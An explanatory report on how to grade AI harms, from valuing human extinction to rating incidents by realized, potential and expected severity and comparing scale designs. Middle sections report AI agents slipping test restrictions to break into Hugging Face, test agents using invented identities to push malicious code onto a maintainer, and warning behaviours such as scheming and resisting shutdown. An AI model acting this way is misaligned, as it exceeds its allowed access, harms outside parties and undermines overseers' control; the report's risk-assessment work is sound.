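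A severity rating assumes that the harm has happened, so it depends on the value of the future that extinction would destroy. High risk in other centuries lowers that value but can't make it negative as long as each century is worth having. Thorstad's argument therefore narrows the gap between Parfit's two wars without reversing their order.

### Discounting the future

Discounting, which economists use to give later benefits less weight, can shrink the gap too. At a rate of 1% a year, one death today counts as much as 145 deaths 500 years from now, and an endless future of equally good years counts only as much as about 100 years at today's weight. But it is hard to explain why the date of a death should matter in itself.

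A more defensible reason to give later centuries less weight is that humanity may not reach them. A 20% chance of extinction per century has the same effect as an annual discount rate of about 0.22%. But nobody knows the true risk, and this uncertainty makes a large difference. Suppose the risk per century is constant and equally likely to be 20% or 0.1%. The expected value of the future is 4 centuries at the higher risk and 999 at the lower, which average to about 500. Averaging the two risks first gives a risk of about 10% and an expected value of only nine centuries.

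Even a small chance that the future is safe noticeably raises its value. The future is worth about 14 centuries if there is a 99% chance that the risk is 20% and a 1% chance that it is 0.1%, compared with four centuries if the risk is certain to be 20%. A pessimist about extinction who isn't certain of the risk should therefore value the future more highly than the 20% figure alone suggests.

Later centuries may also matter less than earlier ones, even if people are sure to reach them. In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, Nick Beckstead lists this among the ethical questions that determine how important it is to prevent extinction. If the first thousand years of art and science were worth more than the next thousand, a billion-year future would not be a million times as valuable as a thousand-year one.

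### Tiny chances of vast losses

Without any discount, the stakes can become large enough to dominate every decision. Bostrom's most conservative estimate assumes that a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years, which makes 10¹⁶ future lives of about 100 years each. Lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then save 10⁸ lives in expectation. By this reasoning, that reduction is 100 times as good as saving a million people for certain.

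Bostrom also considers a figure of 10⁵² lives, mostly of minds running on computers. He gives this figure a 1% chance of being right, then calculates the value of reducing the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. His answer is a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰, but multiplying his own figures gives 10³⁰, which is ten billion times as much. His conclusion would be the same with either number, so careful estimates can no longer guide the decision.

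Philosophers call the willingness to follow such calculations fanaticism. Under them, a speculative project with almost no chance of preventing extinction would always be preferable to a hospital certain to save thousands. It may be just as hard to know whether an action raises or lowers the risk of extinction as to know by how much. Bostrom himself argues that saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more for its indirect effect on existential risk than for the lives saved, and that this effect could be good or bad.

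One response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, such as 1 in a trillion. But an analyst could then divide a 1-in-a-million danger into 10 million separate scenarios, each below the threshold, and ignore them all. Another response is to cap the severity assigned to any outcome. A cap stops vast stakes from dominating, but it brings back saturation for outcomes near the cap.

The problem is less serious if the probabilities aren't tiny. Coleman and colleagues cite a survey of 80 specialists in extinction risk, whose median estimate was a 6% chance of extinction this century. Even a much lower estimate would be far above the probabilities in Bostrom's examples. But a single project may reduce the risk by only a tiny amount, so the problem remains when choosing among projects.

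### Ranking extinction without measuring it

Estimates of the size of the gap differ enormously. Counted in deaths, Parfit's second war is about 1.01 times as bad as his first. Matthew Rendall, a political theorist, quotes an estimate that the second war would be something like a million times worse. He also quotes the legal scholar Richard Posner's 2004 estimate that extinction would cost, "very conservatively", $600 trillion, which is less than $100,000 for each person then alive.

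A committee can build an ordinal scale without settling this question, because it only has to rank the classes. It can put extinction in a separate class above every disaster that humanity survives, even if its members disagree about whether extinction is 1% worse or a million times worse.

If the classes have numbers to add to a likelihood score, the committee has to choose whether to count future lives. With the logarithmic classes described earlier, extinction is in class 9 if the committee counts only present deaths, and in class 16 if it counts Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives. A 1-in-a-billion yearly chance of extinction has a likelihood score of −9, so its total is 0 or 7. Hazard B from the earlier ranking example, which kills a million people, has a total of 0. The two hazards therefore either tie or differ by a factor of ten million, depending on a moral judgment that no study of the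 hazards could settle.

It is more honest to leave the extinction class unnumbered and report its estimated probability separately. Officials who must divide a budget between the two hazards will still have to argue about how much the future matters, but they will do so openly.

The ranking depends on more than Parfit's comparison, because humanity could go extinct without anyone being killed. The table compares two rankings, using universal sterility as the example of such an extinction and assuming that survivors of the 99% war eventually recover.

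| View | Is a war that kills 100% worse than one that kills 99%? | Is universal sterility worse than a war that kills 99%? |
|---|---|---|
| Total happiness matters, and the future will be good | Yes, vastly | Yes |
| Science, art and justice matter most | Yes, vastly | Yes |
| Only people who will exist anyway matter | Yes, by 82 million deaths | No |
| Later lives count 1% less each year | Yes | Depends on how fast survivors recover |
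| Preventing suffering matters most | Perhaps not | Perhaps not |

People who count only those who will exist anyway would accept a top severity class for wars and pandemics that kill everyone, but not one that ranked every form of extinction above every mass killing.

Views that give priority to suffering can reject both rankings, because extinction would prevent all future human suffering. Parfit considered a theory that limits the value of additional happy lives but not the badness of suffering. It implies that a large enough future would be worse than none, even if only one person in ten billion suffered. He called this conclusion absurd, but someone who expects suffering to be far more common could reach a similar one without the theory. Bostrom's 2002 definition of extinction as a disaster assumes that being alive is not worse than not existing. He accepted that voluntary extinction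 would not count as a disaster if Schopenhauer was right that non-existence is better.

Some members of the public also have these doubts. In the control version of the experiment by Schubert and colleagues, 17% of the British participants, 12% of the Americans and 34% of the Oxford students gave a ranking other than "no catastrophe" as best and extinction as worst. Some may have misread the question, and others may have thought that survivors would be worse off than the dead. Coleman and colleagues found that 7% to 9% of people in their US and Chinese samples said extinction within 100 years would be good, and 21% to 27% said it would be neither good nor bad.

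A committee can reasonably adopt the ranking that most people accept. If it records extinction as a separate outcome, with its own probability and death toll, people who reject that ranking can use the same records to rank the outcomes differently.

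## How should a misaligned AI's actions be graded when the harm so far is small?

An assessor should grade the harm a misaligned AI has done separately from the harm the same failure could have done. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody was hurt, so the attack would be S0 on the car standard's injury scale, the same grade as a broken car radio. OpenAI nevertheless called it a "warning shot" for the company and the world in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

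### Why the worst case is harder to bound

Engineers can predict the worst result of a brake failure. The vehicle's weight and speed cap how hard it can hit something, and the number of people in and around it limits how many can die. Engineers can therefore rate the fault from S0 to S3 at the design stage, before it has hurt anyone.

The worst harm a misaligned AI's actions could cause depends on what the system can do, what it has access to and what it is trying to achieve. Suppose three agents each delete files without authorization, and an incident log might describe all three failures in the same words. If the first manages one person's calendar, the failure is a nuisance. If the second manages a hospital's records, patients may get the wrong treatment. If the third controls a power grid and deletes the files to stop its operators from shutting it down, the result could be a catastrophe.

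Unlike a faulty brake's, an AI agent's worst case can also change after an assessor has rated it. A developer can replace the model behind the agent overnight with a more capable one, and a capable agent may look for a way around a safeguard that blocks it.

### Realized, potential and expected severity

Severity can refer to any of three measures:

- Realized severity is the harm that has happened.
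- Potential severity is the worst harm that could plausibly have followed from the same failure.
- Expected severity is the average of the harms that could have followed, with each one weighted by its probability.

Car analysts rate potential severity, while most of the AI reporting rules described earlier depend mainly on realized severity.

Suppose an agent takes control of computers at a water company without permission, and engineers remove it before it causes any harm. The table gives invented estimates of what could have followed.

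| Outcome | Probability | Deaths | Probability × deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers remove the agent in time | 97% | 0 | 0 |
| One town's water is unsafe for a day | 2.9% | 10 | 0.29 |
| Many cities lose safe water for weeks | 0.1% | 100,000 | 100 |

The realized severity is zero, the potential severity is 100,000 deaths, and the expected severity is about 100 deaths. If the worst outcome had a probability of 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the potential severity would stay the same, but the expected severity would fall to about 1.3 deaths.

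These probabilities assume the failure has already happened. To estimate the risk, an analyst would also need to know how often such failures occur. If one occurs every ten years, the original estimates give a risk of about 10 deaths a year.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack began during an internal OpenAI test of how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and meant to keep the models off the internet. The agents got past those restrictions and broke into Hugging Face while looking for a way to pass the test.

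Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents were responsible when it published its *Security incident disclosure* on 16 July 2026. The company reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. It had found no tampering with its public models and datasets, and had checked that its published software was clean. It was still assessing whether the agents had reached customers' data.

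According to OpenAI's August account, the agents also ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. They gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters too, but the events didn't affect OpenAI's customer data or products. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, and OpenAI delayed some of its research at what it called significant cost. The actual harm was therefore some lost money, time and confidentiality.

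The agents' access made the potential harm larger. Other developers download models and software from Hugging Face, so altered copies could have spread to many other systems. Hugging Face's checks indicate that this didn't happen, but they don't show how close it came.

The agents' aims probably kept the harm small. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that all the evidence suggested its models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account of the attack, similarly concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautiously exploring what it could do (Fortune, 2026). An agent with the same access and a reason to cause damage could have done far more.

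OpenAI also, in effect, graded the severity of its incidents by how much access the models had gained rather than by injuries. In an update on 28 July, it said it had found no other activity as severe as the compromise of Hugging Face's platform. It contrasted that compromise with a few cases in which models had used individual accounts on other services, sometimes only to read them.

The severity of the harm done so far gave poor warning of the attack. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. Nobody outside the company had been harmed by then, and the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't understand what the messages meant. OpenAI now says that, in hindsight, it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals. To judge how alarming they should have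 looked in May, one would also need to know how many similar signals led to nothing serious.

### The AI Security Institute's incident

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident later the same month. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported on 5 August that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had attacked real people and organizations during AISI's tests.

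AISI ran a cybersecurity test 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs (about 8%), an agent took unapproved action on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was running without its usual protections against misuse. The 8% isn't the rate for any one model, because Mythos 5 took most of the actions.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used invented online identities to pressure the maintainer. According to the technical paper quoted by Willison, all the agents' attempts failed and, to the best of AISI's knowledge, caused no real-world harm. AISI still treated the matter as "a serious security incident", the law firm Pinsent Masons reported. AISI had not anticipated behaviour this severe, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

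Potential severity depends partly on who uses the project. Malicious code in a hobby program might affect a few dozen people, while the same code in a component of widely used software could reach hospitals and banks. It is also unclear how far the model recognized that it was dealing with real people. If it took them for part of a simulated exercise, its behaviour is weaker evidence of what it would knowingly do to a real victim, though the harm to the project's users would have been the same.

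### A stress test with ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues have tested such cases against their framework for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. The framework has eight criteria, applied in order.

| Criterion | Question for the assessor |
|---|---|
| 1. AI's role | Did AI help to cause the incident? |
| 2. Scope | Does an existing exemption apply, for example for military use? |
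| 3. Immediate escalation | Did AI assist with a CBRN weapon, did a model's weights leave the developer's control, or did the developer lose control of a model? |
| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a cause with other recent ones? |
| 5. Severity | What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? |
| 6. Spread | Does containing it require several countries to cooperate? |
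| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country have effects in others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that exists elsewhere? |

The third criterion doesn't depend on the amount of harm. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, explain that there is little time to intervene in these cases and that no single organization can see the whole path from the failure to its victims. The World Health Organization similarly requires countries to report smallpox no matter how few people are ill.

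An incident assessment can have one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means that countries need to coordinate a response, "alert" means that they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means that no international response is needed. Gomez and colleagues worked through ten incidents and asked what evidence would have been available for each criterion.

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
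| State-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's coding tool to spy on critical infrastructure | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualized images of people without their consent | Escalate |
| Researchers gained access to an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
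| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, with AI's role unconfirmed | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence ran influence campaigns with AI-generated news | Escalate |
| The Pravda network planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |

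Five incidents led to escalation, two led to an alert, and three were discarded. The discarded cases weren't necessarily minor. For example, the military case was outside the scope, and in the shooting case AI was a possible means of detecting the danger, not a cause of the deaths.

The Moltbook case shows the difference between realized and potential severity most clearly. In less than three minutes, the researchers obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which let software log in to an account. Gomez and colleagues rated the realized severity at 2 to 3 and the potential severity, if someone had exploited the weakness, at 4 to 5. The incident therefore did not meet the severity criterion, but it triggered an alert under the near-miss criterion.

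The Grok and ChatGPT cases both scored 3 in several categories of harm, but neither reached 4 in any category on the severity scale's numerical descriptions. The scale rates each category separately and has no rule for combining the ratings. It also lacks suitable descriptions for some of the main harms, such as emotional dependence and loss of dignity.

Gomez and colleagues nevertheless report that both cases were escalated at the severity criterion after the assessor grouped related events. This is hard to explain, because neither case received any score of 4. They may have relied on an overall judgment of the combined harm, since they note that regulators clearly treated both cases as severe. A rule that several 3s count as a 4 would make that judgment explicit, but only if a 3 means roughly the same in every category.

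Grouping the events mattered because each one was small. A single Grok image might score 2 or 3, so an assessor who judged each image separately would never find one that reached the threshold, even though users made about 6,700 an hour at the peak. The Hugging Face attack poses the same problem, since the company's log contained more than 17,000 events, few of which would probably look serious alone.

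Gomez and colleagues didn't test the Hugging Face attack, and its result would depend on what "loss of developer control" means. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July, eight days after its agents first broke into Hugging Face. If that delay counts as losing control, the third criterion requires escalation at once. If losing control also means the developer can't shut the agents down, the attack might only produce an alert as a near miss. Among the ten incidents they did test, the one chosen to represent loss of control was a coding agent's attack on a maintainer, which received only an alert.

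The test is small, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might judge differently. The test is better evidence of where the rules are unclear than of how often they give the right answer.

### Grading by how much control remains

A year before the Hugging Face attack, the research organization RAND found that governments and developers had no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*). It also found no consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs are best.

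Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources undetected. Responders who wait for realized harm may therefore act too late. They recommend that governments agree with developers on a definition and detection criteria, and consider mandatory reporting. Developers should set clear escalation procedures, rehearse them, and prepare containment measures they can use quickly.

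The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, has since proposed a set of levels. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, borrowed the idea of a warning scale from systems such as the UK's terrorism threat levels. They list seven warning behaviours:

- scheming
- deception
- manipulation
- resisting shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without permission
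- pursuing a wrong goal learned in training
- drifting gradually away from safe behaviour

Five severity levels, above a baseline of 0, then describe how far these behaviours have spread and how much control people still have.

| Level | Main signs |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No warning behaviours in research, testing or ordinary use |
| 1, low | Warning behaviours only in research or controlled tests |
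| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in ordinary use, or several studies that find the same behaviour |
| 3, high | Repeated incidents in ordinary use, or two or more warning behaviours in one system |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents with concealment and measurable harm, or systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Control has fundamentally failed, corrective measures don't work, and people suffer harm on a large scale |

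In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Ritika Verma says that the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people could still reverse the situation. At level 3 they can intervene and correct it, while at level 4 they may start to lose that ability.

An event can therefore receive a high level without killing anyone, which an injury scale doesn't allow. But each level combines where a behaviour appears, how common it is and how much control remains, and an event may fit a different level on each of these. The Hugging Face attack began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1. The agents also worked around safety controls, which fits level 4. Hugging Face and OpenAI then stopped them and repaired the damage, so the attack belongs at level 3 or below on Verma's question.

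The levels are better suited to describing the general danger than to grading one incident, much as a terrorism threat level describes a whole country. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the present level, but they report that all seven behaviours have appeared across experiments, academic research and products in use, which seems to rule out level 1. They left detailed countermeasures to later publications, so emergency responders can't yet use the levels to decide what to do. Level 5 has no upper limit, so it would cover both a national crisis and human extinction.

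### Is potential severity too speculative?

Sceptics can object that an assessor who imagines enough further steps can rate almost any security breach as a potential catastrophe. A company might also exaggerate an incident's severity to make its model seem powerful, and an agency might do so to get a larger budget. Developers facing an investigation have an incentive to understate it. If most incidents received the highest potential severity, the rating would no longer help anyone choose between them.

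Aviation offers a partial answer. Gomez and colleagues point out that Annex 13, the International Civil Aviation Organization's rules for investigating accidents, requires investigations of near misses and applies a no-blame principle. When two airliners pass too close to each other, investigators can ask why without waiting for a crash or proving that one was likely to kill a particular number of people. Pilots have less reason to hide a mistake if the investigation isn't meant to punish them. Banking and industrial safety rules also use near misses, but Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI rules that require developers to report them.

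The comparison with aviation makes a stronger case for investigating AI near misses than for rating them numerically. When two airliners are on a collision course, the obvious next event is a collision, and the number of people aboard limits the deaths. After the Hugging Face attack, the agents could have stopped, stolen more data or tampered with public software, and each possibility had a different worst case.

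An assessor can reduce the guesswork by stating what would have had to change for the harm to be greater. In AISI's most serious case, the agent was trying to get a maintainer's approval, so one mistaken approval might have put malicious code into the project. The Hugging Face agents would have needed a different aim, and perhaps more access, to spread altered software. The AISI case did less damage but may have been closer to harming the public.

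Developers can also test some of the possibilities. The Decoder reports that METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, wants investigators to find out whether an agent would have behaved even worse in other circumstances. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation. It found that the instructions and software surrounding the model in ChatGPT could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. If that result holds up, the expected severity is much lower for the public product than for the model under test, although the potential severity may be the same. OpenAI was measuring its own models, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

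The response can also depend on the kind of evidence. In the framework by Gomez and colleagues, a near miss triggers an alert rather than full escalation, so an exaggerated estimate wastes some investigators' time but doesn't start an international emergency. OpenAI has a stronger rule for its own research and expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

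A pause can be worthwhile even if most alerts are harmless. Suppose a pause costs $50,000 and would prevent a break-in that costs $50 million. It pays for itself on average if more than 1 alert in 1,000 would otherwise lead to a break-in. The developer needs only a rough estimate of that rate, and doesn't need to know whether the worst possible outcome is a thousand deaths or a billion.

Estimates of potential severity will also change as investigators learn more. On 16 July, Hugging Face didn't know which model had attacked it or whether customer data was affected. By 26 August, OpenAI had identified the main model and explained what the model was trying to do. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that dated corrections preserve what organizations knew, what changed and why. Assessors could likewise keep their first severity estimate beside the later ones.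 After enough incidents, they could see whether early estimates tend to be too high.

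## Should severity scales for AI be extended, and in what form?

Severity scales for AI should distinguish between disasters of very different sizes. Adding classes at the top would help, but a better design would also rate deaths, geographic extent and recovery time separately, and attach duties to each rating. There is also a serious case for leaving the scales unchanged. A top class can already carry an outright ban, and nobody can check an estimate of a disaster that has never happened. Work on such estimates may also take effort away from helping people whom AI harms now.

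### The case for a bounded scale

A severity scale may not need another class if its top class already requires a developer to stop, because no class can require more than that. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes such a scale, built at OpenAI for Codex, a model that wrote computer code. The scale is adapted from the US military standard, and its top category also starts at one death. Severity and likelihood together determine what the company has to do.

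| Likelihood | Catastrophic | Critical | Major | Minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Stop operations | Stop operations | Stop operations | Management review |
| Probable | Stop operations | Stop operations | Senior managers decide | Management review |
| Occasional | Stop operations | Senior managers decide | Senior managers decide | No review needed |
| Remote | Senior managers decide | Senior managers decide | Management review | No review needed |
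| Improbable | Management review | Management review | Management review | No review needed |

A hazard in one of the "stop" cells calls for the same response whether it could kill ten people or ten million, so debating the number would only delay that response.

The number does matter in the bottom two rows, where a potentially fatal hazard doesn't stop operations. In one sample hazard, a malicious group could use Codex to help build a weapons system that killed civilians or soldiers. Khlaaf and colleagues rated this catastrophic but improbable, because Codex could handle only small, tightly specified problems and struggled with, for example, tasks involving four or more related variables. The hazard was therefore acceptable with management review, the same result as a minor harm that happens frequently. Biased code, which they rated critical and probable, was unacceptable.

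That order was sensible for Codex. But the weapons hazard passed only because the model was weak, and it would still have passed if the weapon could have killed a million people. Khlaaf and colleagues warned that this risk could grow as the model advanced.

The strictest measures also become impractical if the top class includes too much. The catastrophic category in the Codex framework includes "direct harm", which could cover both abusive text that makes one person suffer and the erosion of democracy. A company that stopped operations for every such harm could hardly operate, so someone has to judge which harms are serious enough to justify stopping, and extra classes would at least put that judgment in writing.

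### Estimates that nobody can check

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Heidy Khlaaf, first author on the earlier Codex framework, explains why risks from AI are so hard to estimate. Engineers can measure how often a hardware component breaks because such failures are random, but software fails because of mistakes in its design. In machine learning, the design determines how a model learns but not what it learns. Khlaaf therefore concludes that engineers can't quantify novel AI failures as they have quantified failures in control systems. General-purpose models have so many possible uses that she considers evaluating their safety intractable.

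Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, make a similar criticism of AI companies' safety frameworks. In these frameworks, companies claim, for example, that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without defining the term or giving an acceptable probability. By contrast, a safety function at SIL 4, the strictest level in industrial safety, may fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Adding an "existential" class to a severity scale without defining what belongs in it would have the same problem.

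This is a good objection to vague classes, but it doesn't favour a bounded scale over an extended one. Khlaaf's 2023 argument is mostly about how likely a failure is, and users of a bounded scale have to estimate that too. The weapons hazard was acceptable only because someone judged it improbable. Severity is sometimes easier to estimate than likelihood, because the evidence doesn't have to come from AI. Past pandemics, for example, give some idea of how many people an engineered one could kill. Permanent disempowerment has no such record, so the objection is much stronger there.

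Khlaaf's own remedy would make an extended scale easier to use. She proposes that assessors define an operational design domain, a term from self-driving cars for the conditions in which a system is meant to work safely, such as highways in clear weather. For AI, the domain would include the application, the users and the ways the system connects to the outside world. An assessor who knows these can rule out many severity classes without estimating a probability. A program that only books appointments at one clinic, with no outside connections, could not plausibly cause a pandemic.

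The assessor would have to check what the system can reach as well as what its developer intends it to reach. OpenAI meant to keep the agents that attacked Hugging Face off the internet, so an assessor who considered only the intended domain would have judged the attack impossible.

### Do extreme outcomes crowd out present harms?

Raman and colleagues, citing Khlaaf, warn that a narrow focus on the misuse of advanced and sometimes futuristic capabilities can come at the expense of tackling current hazards. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* similarly argues that a focus on extinction has value but is counterproductive when it crowds out other research or erodes public trust.

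Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and safety organizations use speculative existential risks, along with talk of an arms race with China, to justify putting AI into defence and critical infrastructure before it meets established safety standards. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr distinguished between societies that weigh risk mainly by its effect on society as a whole and those that also weigh how heavily it falls on each person. If the burden on each person counts, disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. Starr thought autocratic governments and military organizations put too much weight on societal risk, while democracies consider both.

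An extended scale that counts only total deaths would encourage people to focus on the risk to society as a whole rather than to each individual. A few hundred deaths from a faulty military system could look acceptable next to a class for billions of deaths. Regulators can guard against this by keeping a separate limit on the risk to each individual, as the UK's Health and Safety Executive does, and by leaving the duties that apply to a single death unchanged when they add a more severe class.

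The Delphi survey by Saeri and colleagues gives little sign of displacement, although its scale had a class for more than 1 million deaths. Environmental harm was among the five risks that stayed above a 10% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations, as was inequality and unemployment. When all the experts chose up to three risks that concerned them most, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%. But the experts did not have to divide a budget, so displacement could still happen when money is short.

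Khlaaf, now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has continued to make this criticism. According to *Related Press*, the institute's list of its media coverage, she said in September 2026 that headlines about OpenAI's agents going rogue told the wrong story and distracted from the real problem. She also objected to AI labs deciding how much life-or-death risk is acceptable. That objection applies to any scale a company writes for itself, whether or not it has an upper limit.

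Khlaaf does not argue in any of these works that the top class should start at one death. That boundary in the Codex framework comes from the military standard. Her complaint that companies leave "catastrophe" undefined is, if anything, a reason to define the larger classes precisely.

### Four ways to extend a scale

A designer could add more classes on a logarithmic scale. Each rating would then show roughly how many people died, and a rater would need to know only which class the toll falls in. Tenfold classes would require ten steps to reach the world population, which is a lot for raters to keep in mind. Saeri and colleagues considered adding a sixth level to close the gap in their financial thresholds, but decided that the extra mental effort would outweigh the gain in precision.

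Wider classes would solve that problem. Five classes that each cover a factor of 100 would run from one death to 10 billion, and the Delphi scale already has five classes. Its two lowest are for harm without deaths, so keeping them would bring the total to seven.

Developers could manipulate ratings near the class boundaries of a logarithmic scale. If stricter duties begin at 10 million deaths, a developer whose system might kill 12 million people has a reason to argue for 9 million. Asking raters to use the upper end of their plausible range would reduce this problem, but the scale would still have no suitable class for a harm that kills nobody.

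If a scale rates deaths, extent and reversibility separately, a permanent loss can get a high rating even when nobody dies. Raters need more information to do this, but they don't need it all at once. In the first hours of an incident, they may know how many regions are affected long before they know how many people have died.

More ratings also give raters more chances to disagree. If two raters agree on each rating 80% of the time, and the ratings are independent, they agree on all three only 51% of the time. Officials may also add the ratings into a single score, which would again hide how harms differ. If each rating ran from 0 to 4, a harm with a huge death toll and quick recovery could get the same total as a permanent harm that killed no one.

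A veto class would forbid any system that could cause certain outcomes, however unlikely. It would give the worst outcomes priority even when they are improbable, which the Codex framework failed to do. The rater would need to know only whether the outcome is possible. But almost nothing has a probability of exactly zero, so a strict veto would forbid nearly every capable system. A regulator could instead ignore chances below 1 in a million a year, but the decision would again depend on a probability that nobody can check. An analyst who estimated 1 in 500,000 would forbid a system that an analyst who estimated 1 in 2 million would allow.

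A veto works better if it applies to a missing safeguard. The US aviation regulator similarly requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. For AI, the rule could be that no single failure, such as a stolen password or a broken monitor, may leave people unable to shut a system down. Testers could disable each safeguard in turn and check whether the others still worked. They would also have to look for shared weaknesses, because a developer could game the rule by presenting two safeguards as independent when both rely on the same password.

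The fourth design replaces classes with a full loss distribution, which gives the probability of each amount of harm. It preserves the most information, including the difference between a likely accident and a rare catastrophe from the same system. It is also the hardest for raters to use, because they have to estimate the chance of outcomes nobody has seen. The result can look far more precise than it is. For an outcome that would kill a billion people, changing the estimated chance from 0.1% to 1% raises the expected toll from 1 million to 10 million deaths, so an assessor could get the answer they wanted by adjusting that one number.

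Ranges convey uncertainty better than single figures. Wisakanto and colleagues compare their coarse bands to probability bounds analysis, in which an analyst gives upper and lower limits, and they require assessors to document their assumptions. Suppose an outcome would kill 10 million people and its yearly chance is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. The expected toll is then between 100 and 10,000 deaths a year. Even the low end is above the toll of a hazard expected to kill one person a year, so an official could still decide which to address first.

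### How well do raters agree?

There is little direct evidence on whether different people would give the same AI outcome the same severity rating. Mylius's spot checks compared a language model's ratings with a human reader's, so they don't measure agreement between people.

Saeri and colleagues measured how much experts agreed on a related question, how vulnerable different groups are to each risk. They counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of experts were within one point of the median and more than 60% chose the median itself. The experts reached consensus on 81% of the items with a median of 5, "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of 3, "moderately vulnerable". On severity, the experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophic outcomes, but that doesn't show they would disagree about which severity class a given outcome belongs in.

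The survey also shows that raters can struggle when a scale has no suitable category. Experts were asked about harm to AI systems themselves, which none of the scale's ten kinds of harm covered, so they were instructed to use the human rights column and adjust it. Many found this difficult, and several said their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question rather than a judgment about the risk. Raters would probably have similar trouble with loss of control on a scale designed for injuries.

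Security experts have faced the same problem with threat scores. Khlaaf notes that critics find these scores subjective and lacking in academic rigour. Researchers could run a fair, cheap test of AI severity scales by giving 20 raters 50 written outcomes to grade under two or more designs and measuring how often the raters agree. Regulators should want that result before making a scale compulsory.

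### Four outcomes on five scales

The table compares the existing scales with a design that uses separate ratings. ISO 26262 and California's SB 53 were not written for all of these events, so some entries show the result of applying their thresholds anyway. The last column uses tenfold bands for deaths and recovery times invented for the example.

| Outcome | ISO 26262 | SB 53 | Delphi scale | Harm Severity Level | Deaths; extent; recovery time |
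|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with one death | S3 | Below the threshold | Substantial | 1 | 1–9; one site; under a year |
| Hospital-network failure with 60 deaths | S3 | Above the threshold, if the cause qualifies | Substantial | 2 | 10–99; one region; under a year |
| Pandemic with 10 million deaths | S3 | Above the threshold, if the cause qualifies | Catastrophic | 5 | 10–99 million; worldwide; 1–10 years |
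| Permanent disempowerment without deaths | S0 | Below the threshold, unless property losses exceed $1 billion | Catastrophic | 1, if graded by deaths | 0; worldwide; never |

ISO 26262 gives the three fatal outcomes the same rating and ranks disempowerment below them. SB 53 separates the crash from the hospital failure but groups the hospital failure with the pandemic. It also treats disempowerment like the crash, since neither reaches the casualty threshold. The hospital failure would qualify under SB 53 if an AI system caused it through a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but probably not if a scheduling error caused it.

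If the rater considers only deaths, the Delphi scale puts the crash and the hospital failure in the same "substantial" class, which covers 1 to 99 casualties. A rater who considered infrastructure damage would separate them, because hospitals that can't function are "substantial", while a crash would cause at most a brief, local disruption, which is "negligible". The pandemic and disempowerment both fall in the scale's top class, which includes authoritarian lock-in as well as more than 1 million deaths. The Harm Severity Levels separate the fatal outcomes well but put disempowerment at the same level as the crash if the assessor counts only deaths.

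The separate ratings distinguish all four outcomes but rank only some of them. On every rating, the pandemic is at least as bad as the hospital failure, which is at least as bad as the crash. Disempowerment causes fewer deaths than any of the other three but takes longer to recover from, so the ratings alone don't show where it ranks. Few people would rank it below a single fatal crash. Whether it is worse than the pandemic is a moral question, and any scale that ranked the two would rely on a value judgment that its numbers don't show.

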